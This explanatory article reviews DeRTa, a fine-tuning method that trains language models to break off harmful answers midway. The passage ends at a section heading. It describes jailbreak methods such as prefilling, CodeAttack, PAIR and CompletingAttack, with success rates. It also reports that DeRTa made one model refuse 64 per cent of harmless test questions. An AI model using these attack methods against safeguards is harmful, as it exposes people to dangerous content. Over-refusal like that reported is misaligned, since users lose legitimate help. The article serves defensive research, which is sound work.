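# DeRTa: training language models to refuse partway through a response

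## Why do safety-tuned models refuse only at the start of a response?

Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa) fine-tunes large language models to refuse a harmful request at any point in a response. It adds harmful answers to the training data and teaches the model to break them off. Youliang Yuan, Wenxiang Jiao, Pinjia He, Zhaopeng Tu and four co-authors developed it at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (Shenzhen), Tencent AI Lab and two partner institutions. They released it in July 2024 and published the paper, *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao et al., 2025), a year later at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

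When a safety-trained model refuses, it nearly always does so in its first few words. Once it has started to answer, it rarely stops to refuse, and DeRTa is designed to address this pattern.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, given the request and everything written so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. The probability of a whole response r to a request q is therefore a product:

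P(r | q) = P(r₁ | q) × P(r₂ | q, r₁) × P(r₃ | q, r₁, r₂) × …

Every factor after the first depends on the tokens before it, so an early token bears on the whole of the rest.

Developers teach a model to refuse through safety tuning. They pair harmful requests with safe responses, usually refusals, and train the model to make those responses more probable. For a request q and its safe response r, training minimises −log P(r | q), averaged over the pairs. This loss is the sum of −log P(rᵢ | q, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁) over the tokens rᵢ of the safe response. The training method is maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), which developers also use to train a model to imitate any other text.

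In each of those terms, the tokens before position i come from the safe response, so the model is trained to continue a refusal with more refusal. No term covers what it should write after half a harmful answer, because the data never contains one.

That gap matters because of jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a safety-tuned model comply with a harmful request. Many jailbreaks work by getting the model to start its response as if it will comply. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first tokens of the response and the model continues from there. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can do this.

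### Refusal position bias

In safety data, phrases such as "Sorry", "I cannot" and "I apologize" almost always appear within the first few tokens of the response. Yuan and colleagues call this refusal position bias, and they argue that models tuned on such data struggle to refuse later in a response.

The evidence comes from six kinds of attack on two of Meta's chat models, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and LLaMA3-70B-Instruct. The researchers recorded where refusal words appeared in the responses. Out of 800 queries, the 8B model produced 478 responses with a refusal word in the first five tokens and 2 with one later. For the 70B model the figures were 441 and 2. (The query numbers that the paper gives for the separate attacks add up to 900, a discrepancy it does not explain.) When the first five tokens contained no refusal word, one appeared later in only about 0.6 per cent of responses (2 of 322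 for the 8B model and 2 of 359 for the 70B model).

Yuan and colleagues infer two weaknesses from this. The model must decide whether to refuse from the request alone, before it has written any of the answer, which could reveal the request's purpose. It has also learned to associate refusal with the start of a response, so it has no way to stop once it has begun writing unsafe text.

The paper illustrates this with CodeAttack, a jailbreak disguised as a routine programming task. The request asks the model to complete a partly written program. At the first token, the model has only a coding task to respond to, so it starts writing code. As it fills in the program, a harmful question takes shape, and the model answers it as part of the code.

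The example is better evidence for the second weakness than for the first. The request contains the words of the harmful question from the start, but in disguise. The question appears in plain form only partway through the response, when the model writes it out. To refuse at that point, the model would need the ability to stop midway.

### Shallow safety alignment

A month before DeRTa appeared, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) reached a very similar diagnosis in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by looking at the models' token probabilities. They call the problem shallow safety alignment because tuning changes what the model is likely to write in the first few tokens of a response and leaves the rest much as it was.

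The first experiment used base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no safety tuning. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output 68.6 per cent of the time. Prefilling its response with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1 per cent. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. A base model has already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal once it has begun. Safety tuning can therefore take a shortcut and only raise the probability that a response opens with a refusal.

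To test whether tuned models take this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base model at each token position. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate harmful answers to the benchmark's instructions. They then gave both models the same instruction, followed by the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after them, which means that some way into a harmful answer, the tuned model predicts much as the untuned one does.

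The product formula shows why this is dangerous. Suppose, in the extreme case, that tuning cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leaves all the later factors at one. The product is then zero and the model looks safe, but anyone who can supply the first token gets the rest of the answer. Real models come close to this. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the tuned version, gave no harmful answers to the benchmark's plain requests. Its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer, rose to 42.1 per cent with five tokens of a harmful answer prefilled and to 57.0 per cent with forty.

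Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness partly to human-written training examples, since nobody would naturally write half a harmful answer and then refuse to continue. They also give a reason that applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards or penalises responses the model itself generates. A model that already opens with a refusal hardly ever generates a harmful opening, so there is almost never a harmful continuation for RLHF to penalise.

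To supply the missing examples, they took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal. The refusal came directly after the request half the time, as usual, and after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. These later refusals make the text incoherent, because the answer stops in the middle of an instruction and an apology follows, so neither human writers nor the model would be likely to produce it. They also trained the model on harmless requests with its original answers, to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

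After this training, the ASR with forty prefilled tokens fell from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent. The ASR fell less against GCG, an attack that uses an automated search to find a string of characters to append to the request, going from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent on the same benchmark. Helpfulness, measured by win rate against a reference model, fell slightly from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. The DeRTa paper uses this method as a baseline called RecAug, and later papers call it deep alignment.

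In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to teach models the same ability through preference training, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. They generated 750,000 such pairs, ranking early corrections above late ones and late corrections above none.

Yuan and colleagues cite both projects as concurrent work and claim two differences from them. First, they start from the position of refusals in the data, while Qi and colleagues start from the model's probabilities. This is mostly a difference of viewpoint, since Qi and colleagues also blame what the data leave out. The second difference is substantive. Yuan and colleagues claim that training on harmful openings followed by refusals, which is one of DeRTa's two components, does not by itself protect a model against attacks such as CodeAttack. The case for a further training term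 depends on this claim.

### Does the count show that the data are to blame?

The count of refusal positions covers what two finished models wrote under attack. It fits the explanation that the data caused the bias, but it would also fit other explanations, because it does not show where refusals appeared in the data Meta used or compare models trained on different data.

The premise about safety data holds up. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, sampled 256 examples from a public safety dataset and found that most of the responses containing a refusal opened with it and then gave reasons. It is harder to say whether this arrangement makes models refuse only at the start. In the DeRTa paper's own experiments, when the base LLaMA3-70B was tuned on conventional safety data, about 20 per cent of the refusal words in its safe responses fell somewhere other than the start, which is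 a minority but far more than 2 in 443.

A result from Xu and colleagues complicates the claim that safety-tuned models refuse only at the start. They prefilled harmful openings of 10 to 80 tokens in ten open models and checked whether each model corrected itself within the next 32 tokens. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the smaller of the two models in the DeRTa count, did so about 96 per cent of the time, so it clearly has some way of refusing after the start. Llama-2-7B-Chat corrected itself 62 per cent of the time, and the largest Qwen2 model 18 per cent.

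The two findings are compatible if models under attack often fail to recognize that a request is harmful. Xu and colleagues used undisguised harmful requests, whereas most of the attacks behind the DeRTa count disguise or reframe them. A model that sees through the disguise will tend to refuse at once, and one that doesn't may have no more reason to refuse at the fiftieth token than at the first. Late refusals would then be rare in the count even if the model were capable of them. This weakens the claim that models have no mechanism for stopping, but it does less to weaken the practical complaint that the mechanism isn't triggered when harm emerges midway through a response.

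Another explanation, from Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, is the training procedure. A base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so the later words of a refusal are easy to predict. Training adjusts a model's weights in proportion to a signal called the gradient, and the gradient for a token shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for that token approaches one. The later words therefore change the model little, and most of the change comes from the opening words. Their theorem assumes near-certain predictions, but the probabilities they measured at later positions were around 0.5, which they regard as high for open-ended text. The theorem thus describes an idealised version of what happens.

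Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, proved a related result, that gradient-based alignment concentrates on the positions where harm is decided and vanishes beyond them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the weak training signal at later tokens to the token-by-token loss that all the common methods share. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) attributes shallow alignment to a mix of causes, including the human habit of refusing first, the penalties that keep a tuned model close to its base, and the outsized influence of early tokens. That alignment is shallow is little disputed, and *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats it as a known property of current models.

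Experiments that change the training data are better evidence of the cause than counts of outputs. Kim and Kim took the same 256 safety examples and moved the refusal sentence from the beginning of the response to the middle or the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with plainly harmful requests stayed between 2 and 4 per cent wherever the refusal was placed. Moving the refusal to the end did reduce over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. On one benchmark of such requests, compliance rose from 39 per cent with the refusal first to 60 per cent with it last. They did not test the moved refusals against jailbreaks. The text before the refusal also explained why the request was harmful, so the model learned to refuse late in a response that was safe throughout.

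Lyu and colleagues changed what came before the refusal. They further trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful requests with plain refusals, and another on the same requests with the refusal placed after the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer. With 25 to 100 tokens prefilled, the ASR was 75 to 84 per cent for the first copy and 4 to 21 per cent for the second. The training data therefore do govern whether a model can start refusing partway through a response. This result is also expected on the gradient account, because a refusal is an improbable continuation of a harmful answer, so training has plenty to correct. "Position" is a slightly misleading word for the fault, though, because ordinary safety data lack refusals that follow harmful text, and moving a refusal further down a safe response does not supply them.

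## How does DeRTa train a model to refuse at any point?

DeRTa trains the model on refusals that follow harmful text, which standard safety data lacks. Each safety example already has a harmful request q and a safe response r, and DeRTa adds h, a harmful answer to q. The model reads some or all of h during training.

### The two terms of the loss

For a harmful answer of n tokens, h₁ … hₙ, the loss in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* is:

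L = −log P(r | q, h₁ … hₖ) − Σₜ₌₁ⁿ log P("sorry" | q, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

Training minimises the average of L over all triples (q, r, h). P is the probability the model gives to the text left of the bar after reading the text right of it. Σ adds up the terms for positions t from 1 to n, and "sorry" stands for a single refusal token. k is chosen at random from 0 to n and sets how much of the harmful answer comes before the safe response.

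The first term is MLE with a harmful response prefix, which is the first k tokens of the harmful answer. When k is 0, there is no prefix, and the term is the ordinary safety-tuning loss. When k is 40, the model reads the request and the first 40 tokens of the harmful answer, and training raises the probability that the whole safe response comes next. Qi and colleagues' remedy works in nearly the same way, but they placed half of their refusals directly after the request. If every value of k is equally likely, DeRTa's first term places the safe response there only about 1% of the time for a 100-token harmful answer.

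The second term is Reinforced Transition Optimization (RTO). It makes "sorry" the target at every position of the harmful answer, starting immediately after the request. RTO uses the usual next-token loss. Despite its name, it is not reinforcement learning, because it has no reward and the model generates no responses during training. Since the probabilities at each position sum to one, raising the probability of "sorry" also lowers the probability of the tokens that would continue the harmful answer.

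Harmful tokens serve as context in both terms of the loss, but the model is never trained to predict them. Yuan and colleagues point out that if the prefix counted towards the loss, the model would learn to write something harmful first and apologise afterwards. Their statement that harmful tokens receive no gradient is imprecise, because the gradient from the refusal passes back through the model's processing of the harmful text. Without that gradient, the model could not learn to react to the text.

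Each example in the first term contains one switch from harmful text to refusal, followed by the complete refusal. RTO contains n switches, but only the first token of each refusal, "sorry". Its contexts contain only the request and harmful tokens, so it doesn't train the model on what to write after "sorry". The model has to learn the rest of the refusal from the first term or from pretraining, since even base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun.

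The two terms may sometimes conflict. In the paper's diagrams, the safe response opens with "sorry", the same token that RTO uses. But a sample refusal in the paper's code repository, RobustNLP's *DeRTa*, opens with "I'm sorry". For that example, the two terms have different targets at the same point, so the model has to divide its probability between them. Either opening leads to a refusal, so the conflict probably does little harm.

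RTO also makes more use of each harmful answer than prefix training can. During training, a transformer computes a prediction for every position of a text in a single pass, so one pass over the request and the harmful answer yields all n of RTO's losses. Prefix training would need n separate examples to cover the same positions, and DeRTa's data have one per triple. RobustNLP's data script cuts each prefix before training starts, so k stays the same each time the model sees the example. With 3,000 triples, prefix training offers 3,000 places to switch to a refusal, while RTO would offer 300,000 if the harmful answers averaged 100 tokens.

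### A worked example

Suppose the harmful answer has five tokens, A B C D E, and a model gives "sorry" a high probability at the start and low probabilities afterwards. The figures below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Position | Text the model has read | Probability of "sorry" | RTO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 2 | q A | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 3 | q A B | 0.05 | 3.00 |
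| 4 | q A B C | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| 5 | q A B C D | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Total | | | 14.04 |

About 98 per cent of the loss comes from the positions after the first, and ordinary safety tuning would leave all of it out. If the safe response opens with "sorry", the ordinary loss for that token would be 0.22, and the other four probabilities would not affect it. A second model that gave "sorry" a probability of 0.8 at all five positions would have the same ordinary loss for that token, but its RTO loss would be only 1.12. A prefix example with k = 3 would include the loss of 3.91 at the fourth position and the loss for the rest of the refusal, but not the losses at the other positions.

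For this kind of loss, the gradient pushes up the model's score for the target token with a strength equal to one minus the token's current probability. This push is 0.20 at the first position and between 0.90 and 0.99 at the other four, which together supply 95 per cent of the total. The later words of an ordinary refusal give the weak training signal that Lyu and colleagues describe, whereas RTO's signal stays strong at every depth until the model has learned to switch to a refusal.

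Suppose a prefilling attack supplies token A, and the other numbers stay the same. At each later position, the probability of the harmful token is at most 1 minus the probability of "sorry". For the first model, the probability of B C D E is therefore at most 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.83. For the second model, the limit is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016.

Because the limit shrinks at every token, even a modest probability of refusal at each position makes a refusal likely somewhere in a long answer. With a 0.1 chance of "sorry" at each of 100 positions, the model would have less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of reaching the end without one. This applies when the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, but Yuan and colleagues tested their models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. A 0.1 chance of "sorry" then has no effect if another token is more probable,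 so training has to make "sorry" the most probable token.

### How the code differs from the formula

The formula adds up the RTO losses, whereas the code averages them. RobustNLP uses PyTorch's standard cross-entropy function, which by default divides the total by the number of target tokens in the batch. Taken alone, the worked example would have a loss of 14.04 ÷ 5, or 2.81. A real batch mixes many examples and divides all their losses by the same number, so averaging doesn't change their relative weight. A harmful answer of 200 tokens still contributes ten times as many loss terms as a refusal of 20. Neither the formula nor the code has a coefficient to adjust the balance between the two terms.

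In the code, each term has its own training items. For an RTO item, the program takes the request and the full harmful answer and replaces every target in the answer, including the end-of-text marker, with the token ID for "sorry". The model is therefore trained to produce "sorry" even after a complete harmful answer, instead of stopping there. For reproducing the work, the code is a more reliable guide than the sample items in the repository's documentation, some of which do not match their descriptions. The sample labelled as ordinary safety tuning contains a harmful answer, and the one labelled as RTO repeats the prefix example.

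The appendix of *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* lists a "dropout rate" for the "Sorry" token but does not define it. Yuan and colleagues used a rate of 95 per cent when they trained all of a model's weights, and 0 per cent when they used LoRA, a method described below that needs less computing power. Dropout normally means switching off random parts of a network during training. Here it probably means omitting a random share of the "sorry" targets.

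It's unclear from the repository what share of the targets DeRTa drops when it trains all the weights. The script for this has "drop_5_percent" in its name, which could mean that it drops or keeps 5 per cent of them. The documentation shows only the LoRA code, which drops none.

A harmful answer of 100 tokens would have about 5 "sorry" targets under one reading and about 95 under the other. Random omission would still let RTO reach every depth somewhere in the dataset. But if the 95 per cent figure means what it appears to mean, the smaller models trained on far fewer RTO targets than the formula describes, and only the larger models trained on all of them.

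### Data, settings and cost

The main experiments start from base models, so a single round of training has to teach them both to follow instructions and to refuse. Yuan and colleagues used 60,000 ordinary examples from Evol-Instruct, a dataset in which a language model rewrote simple instructions into more complex ones. They removed examples with safety-related content, using ChatGPT and a search for phrases such as "as an AI", so almost all the refusals in the training mix come from the safety data.

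For the safety data, the researchers sampled 3,000 harmful instructions from BeaverTails, a public dataset for safety research, and obtained safe responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo. To get harmful responses, they tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on 330 harmful questions with harmful answers so that it would comply, then had it answer the 3,000 instructions. GPT-3.5 then improved the grammar, varied the wording and removed any safety warnings from these answers. A warning inside a harmful answer would have blurred the contrast between harmful text and refusal that the method relies on.

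Each triple produces one prefix item and one RTO item, so the safety data come to 6,000 items, about 9 per cent of the total of 66,000. Training makes two passes over the data in batches of 128, or roughly 1,030 updates to the weights.

For the two smaller models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, Yuan and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. For Mistral's 8×7B model and LLaMA3-70B they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

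W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here r is the rank, the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a scaling constant. Youliang Yuan's model card, *llama3-70b-lora-derta*, gives a rank of 96 and an α of 16, with corrections in both the attention and feed-forward layers. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, a common size in the 70B model, full fine-tuning would train about 67 million numbers, while LoRA at this rank trains about 1.6 million.

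The two set-ups also cut training examples off at different lengths, 1,024 tokens for full fine-tuning and 512 for LoRA, including the request. The larger models, which used LoRA, were therefore trained to refuse at any point within roughly the first 500 tokens of a response. Refusal beyond that depends on the behavior generalizing to longer texts.

Yuan and colleagues' scripts run the training on eight GPUs. They say the method adds no computation in training or in use, and it needs no separate detector to check the model's output. An existing chat model may need less training. For a released version of LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, the model card *lora_Meta-Llama-3-70B_derta* reports only 100 further steps with DeRTa, about a tenth of the full run.

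### Why the ordinary examples matter

The 60,000 ordinary examples penalize the model for giving "sorry" a high probability everywhere, which would be the easiest way to reduce the RTO loss but would make the model useless. At each position of a harmless answer, the target is the actual next word. If the model gave "sorry" a probability of 0.9 there, the correct word could have at most 0.1, and the loss on that word would be at least 2.30. To keep the total loss low, the model has to raise the probability of "sorry" after harmful text and keep it near zero after harmless text.

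DeRTa also trains the model on safe responses, where the target at each position is the next word of the refusal. A model that predicted "sorry" at every position after a harmful request would do badly on these responses, so the model has to learn to distinguish a response that is refusing the request from one that is answering it.

Because the request in every triple is openly harmful, the loss does not require the model to judge the response's content separately from the request. The model could learn to write "sorry" whenever the request is openly harmful and the response has begun to comply, without learning to recognize harm that first becomes visible in the response. It needs to recognize such harm to refuse disguised requests, such as those in CodeAttack.

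Yuan and colleagues expect it to develop anyway. They argue that a harmful prefix adds context to the request and so helps the model better understand unsafe content, even though real users seldom include one. This is a prediction about how the training generalises, which the form of the loss does not guarantee.

DeRTa balances its refusal training with ordinary instructions, which are clearly harmless, while its BeaverTails requests are clearly harmful. It includes no set of harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones, so the model gets little direct guidance on where to draw the line. The model may therefore refuse harmless requests, and RTO could lead it to do so in the middle of a legitimate answer as well as at the start.

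## What did the authors' own tests show?

Yuan and colleagues found that DeRTa made jailbreaks far less successful on every model they tuned, and that most of the improvement came from RTO. DeRTa also made LLaMA3-70B refuse nearly two-thirds of a set of harmless questions that look harmful, a problem their main helpfulness tests didn't detect.

### How they tested it

They tuned four base models with DeRTa: LLaMA3 at 8B and 70B, and Mistral at 7B and 8×7B. As a control, they tuned another copy of each on the same ordinary examples plus 6,000 conventional safety examples, the same number of safety items as DeRTa used. They also applied DeRTa to LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for helpfulness and safety.

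The test set has 200 harmful questions, half from Do-Not-Answer and half from HarmBench, two public collections. The researchers used these questions to test six attacks, but used only 50 questions for the two attacks that need the most computing.

| Attack | How it works | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | Disguises the request as a program for the model to complete | 200 |
| PAIR | Uses a second language model to reword the request repeatedly until it looks harmless | 50 |
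| JailbreakChat | Places the request inside a jailbreak prompt that users shared online | 200 |
| SelfCipher | Combines role-play with sample exchanges in which a model complies | 200 |
| CompletingAttack | Rewords the request as a statement to continue, and strips the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's | 200 |
| AutoDAN | Breeds natural-sounding jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm | 50 |

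Human judges counted a response as unsafe if it addressed the harmful question and gave specific harmful information or instructions, even if it included disclaimers. The paper does not report how many judges there were, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which model had written each response.

The researchers tested helpfulness with GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and AlpacaEval (general requests, with GPT-4 as the judge). They mention 500 items but don't make clear whether that is the total or the number from each test. The GSM8K and MMLU scores are all multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with 500 questions from each.

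### Attack success and helpfulness

In the table below, "before" means the control copy for the four base models and Meta's released version for LLaMA3-70B-Instruct. The ASR is a plain average over the attacks, and the helpfulness score is an average over the three tests.

| Model | Attacks | ASR before (%) | ASR with DeRTa (%) | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness with DeRTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
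| LLaMA3-70B | 6 | 70.6 | 8.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| Mistral 8×7B | 6 | 77.1 | 12.6 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 6 | 34.9 | 2.2 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 5 | 57.3 | 9.6 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 55.2 | 15.9 | 47.8 | 47.0 |

For Mistral 8×7B, the paper's text reports a larger fall in the average rate of harmful answers, from 79.1 to 8.7 per cent. Both averages exclude CodeAttack, on which the model still gave a harmful answer 32.0 per cent of the time. They match the paper's comparison of model sizes, which omits CodeAttack because the small models often failed to follow its instructions.

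The choice of attacks favours DeRTa a little, because it includes CompletingAttack, which Yuan and colleagues devised. This attack makes the model continue a text that is already under way, so it directly targets the weakness they set out to fix. The overall result doesn't depend on it, since the average for LLaMA3-70B would still fall from 65.7 to 9.8 per cent if it were left out.

The researchers also ran GCG, the automated search for a string to append to the request, on the two small models. The ASR fell from 32 to 2 per cent for LLaMA3-8B and from 50 to 16 per cent for Mistral-7B. They trained further copies of both small models with LoRA, the method they used for the large ones, and the average ASR over the other five attacks was 12.6 and 13.7 per cent. DeRTa therefore works with either training method, although it is uncertain how many "sorry" targets full fine-tuning drops.

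Before DeRTa, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct already had an attack success rate of 3 per cent or less on half the attacks (JailbreakChat, SelfCipher and AutoDAN). Nearly all of its improvement came from the other three, where the rate fell from 80.5 to 5.5 per cent on CodeAttack, from 90.0 to 5.5 on CompletingAttack and from 36.0 to 2.0 on PAIR. The resulting average is the lowest in the paper, but the comparison is also the least controlled. No copy of the model received the same further training without DeRTa, so some of the change could come from the extra tuning itself.

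The same goes for this model's loss of helpfulness. All three of its scores fell, with the largest drop on AlpacaEval, from 97.8 to 94.3. The base models' scores changed little, some rising and some falling, and a difference of a point or two on a 500-question test could easily be chance.

The paper also reports lower attack success rates for LLaMA3-70B trained with DeRTa than for a 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. On CodeAttack, GPT-4 Turbo gave harmful answers 82.5 per cent of the time, against 21.5 per cent for LLaMA3-70B. On PAIR, the figures were 40.0 and 24.0 per cent. PAIR, one of the attacks that adjust their wording as they go, remained the most successful attack on all four base models after DeRTa training, reaching 44 per cent on Mistral-7B.

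### Which of the two terms did the work?

Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA3-70B with each term separately and then with both. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, and the last row gives the averages over the six attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary tuning | Harmful prefix only | RTO only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 86.0 | 88.0 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| PAIR | 76.0 | 78.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 |
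| JailbreakChat | 41.0 | 35.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| SelfCipher | 51.5 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CompletingAttack | 95.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| AutoDAN | 74.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 70.6 | 47.3 | 14.6 | 8.8 |

Training on harmful prefixes helps a great deal against CompletingAttack, which closely resembles the training examples. It does not help against CodeAttack or PAIR, which hide the purpose of the request. RTO cuts the success rates of both by more than half, which supports the paper's claim that harmful prefixes alone are not enough.

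Adding the prefixes to RTO brings a smaller gain. PAIR's success rate falls from 36 to 24 per cent, a difference of six questions out of 50, and the difference on AutoDAN is five questions. A gap of that size is weak evidence on its own, but the success rate fell for five of the six attacks and was already zero for the sixth.

RecAug, the paper's version of Qi and colleagues' method, has the same ASR as the ablation's prefix-only model on all six attacks, so the two are almost certainly the same model. The difference between DeRTa's average ASR of 8.8 per cent and RecAug's 47.3 per cent is therefore due to RTO.

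It is less clear how DeRTa would compare with the recipe Qi and colleagues published, which started from a chat model and kept half of the refusals at the start of the response. If RecAug used DeRTa's random prefix lengths, its training data contained far fewer refusals that began at the first token. That could have weakened it against attacks such as PAIR, where an early refusal is the simplest defence.

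Two other baselines, GoalPriority and SoFA, train a model to follow higher-ranked instructions first, so that a developer's safety prompt outranks the user's request. SoFA was the strongest baseline, with an average attack success rate of 40.3 per cent. It matched DeRTa on SelfCipher and slightly beat it on AutoDAN (no harmful answers in 50, against one for DeRTa), but CompletingAttack succeeded against it 91.0 per cent of the time. GoalPriority averaged 64.9 per cent, not much better than ordinary tuning.

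### Could the harmful answers alone explain the gain?

To test whether exposure to the harmful answers in the training data could by itself explain DeRTa's results, the researchers trained LLaMA3-70B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. The preferred response was the refusal, and the rejected one was the same harmful answer that DeRTa used. They started from the model with ordinary safety tuning and trained it for one pass.

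DPO lowered the attack success rate on SelfCipher from 51.5 to 17.5 per cent, but the rate on CodeAttack was 87.5 per cent, slightly above the 86.0 per cent under ordinary tuning. DPO's average over the six attacks was 60.9 per cent. The pattern was similar on LLaMA3-8B, where the average was 51.2 per cent for DPO and 9.6 per cent for DeRTa. Yuan and colleagues suggest that SelfCipher is the exception because its prompt includes harmful answers, which DPO had taught the model to recognise.

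The result makes sense because DPO compares a refusal with a harmful answer, and the two differ from the first token. Training can therefore favour the refusal by making the harmful opening less likely, and the model gets no practice in breaking off a harmful answer it has begun. The experiment shows that including harmful answers in training is not enough to teach this. It is weaker evidence about DPO in general, because the paper reports only one set-up, in which the rejected answers to ordinary requests came from a very small model with half a billion parameters.

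### Does the model really stop midway?

In LLaMA3-70B's safe responses, about 20 per cent of refusal words came after the start with ordinary tuning, compared with 50 to 55 per cent with the variants of DeRTa. Models trained with RTO also refused much later, with a refusal word beyond the 30th token in 22.3 per cent of responses.

The prefix-only model also falls within the range of 50 to 55 per cent, yet CodeAttack succeeded against it 88 per cent of the time. The 50 to 55 per cent range covers only safe responses, so a model whose refusals often come late can still fail to refuse most disguised requests. RTO seems to add recognition of harm in unfamiliar forms. Yuan and colleagues make a similar point when they describe CodeAttack as outside the training distribution.

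The paper also gives an example in which the model begins to fill in the program, then refuses just before the harmful content would appear. But its count of refusal positions pools all the attacks, so it does not show how many of the CodeAttack refusals came midway and how many came at the start.

A late refusal is of limited use if the model has already given the harmful content. Under the judging rules, a response is "not unsafe" if it gives only partial information that would not let the user complete the harmful task. This could have hidden the problem, since a model that wrote two steps of a plan and then apologised might pass.

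The researchers rescored the results for LLaMA3-70B, counting any response that contained a harmful step or piece of information as a failure. A response that opened agreeably but immediately apologised still counted as safe. The average attack success rate rose only from 8.8 to 9.5 per cent. It rose from 21.5 to 22.5 per cent for CodeAttack, from 1.5 to 2.5 for JailbreakChat and from 4.0 to 6.0 for CompletingAttack, a total of eight more responses. So in nearly all the other safe responses, the model refused before giving any harmful information.

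### The cost in over-refusal

GSM8K, MMLU and AlpacaEval mostly contain clearly harmless requests, so they cannot show whether a model has become too cautious. Yuan and colleagues tested for this with *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built for the purpose. It has 250 harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that share vocabulary with harmful ones. They are divided into ten types of 25 questions each, including figures of speech, video games and historical events. Another 200 questions are harmful counterparts, which help identify models that comply with everything.

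LLaMA3-70B refused 18.8 per cent of the harmless questions with ordinary tuning and 64.0 per cent with DeRTa. The original Llama 2 chat model, which Röttger and colleagues used as their main example of exaggerated caution, refused 38 per cent outright and another 21.6 per cent in part. The DeRTa paper does not say whether its figures include partial refusals, so the two results are only roughly comparable, but 64 per cent is very high either way. This refusal rate also contradicts the abstract's claim that the method improves safety "without compromising performance".

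Röttger and colleagues think over-refusal arises because models react to words such as "kill" instead of the meaning of the whole question, and they suggest training on contrasting examples as one remedy. Yuan and colleagues tried something close to this by adding 200 XSTest samples to the training data and testing on the rest. Over-refusal fell to 18.0 per cent, but the average ASR rose from 8.8 to 13.2 per cent. The headline ASR of 8.8 per cent and the acceptable over-refusal rate therefore come from different models. Yuan and colleagues call the loss of safety minor, although harmful answers rose by half.

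Training on part of a test makes the rest of it easier. XSTest's questions fall into narrow types and were written by the same people, so a model that has seen most of the questions about video games will probably answer the last few correctly. If all 200 samples came from the harmless questions, only 50 were left for testing, and 18.0 per cent would be nine questions. With so few, the true rate for questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 31 per cent. Röttger and colleagues, who created XSTest, warn that a good result on it does not necessarily show a general strength.

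The experiment does show that the RTO loss doesn't inevitably cause over-refusal, since a few hundred examples among 66,000 were enough to reduce it. A separate benchmark would be needed to test whether the model became less cautious with other kinds of borderline requests. XSTest has also become easy for newer models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which has results for 81 models, now marks it as saturated.

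The over-refusal result also casts doubt on the jailbreak results, because a model that had become more likely to say "sorry" in any suspicious context would do better against every attack without getting better at recognising harm. The 13.2 per cent figure is the best evidence against this explanation, since most of the protection remained when over-refusal returned to the level of ordinary tuning. A more direct test would count refusals of harmless tasks presented in CodeAttack's format, but the paper does not report one. It also does not give separate XSTest results for the two terms, which would show whether RTO causes the extra refusals.

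Reducing over-refusal often makes a model somewhat less safe. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) reports the same trade-off for methods that don't change the model's weights. These methods made models answer more harmless requests but could also weaken their protection against harmful ones.

### Other languages, sampling and adaptive attacks

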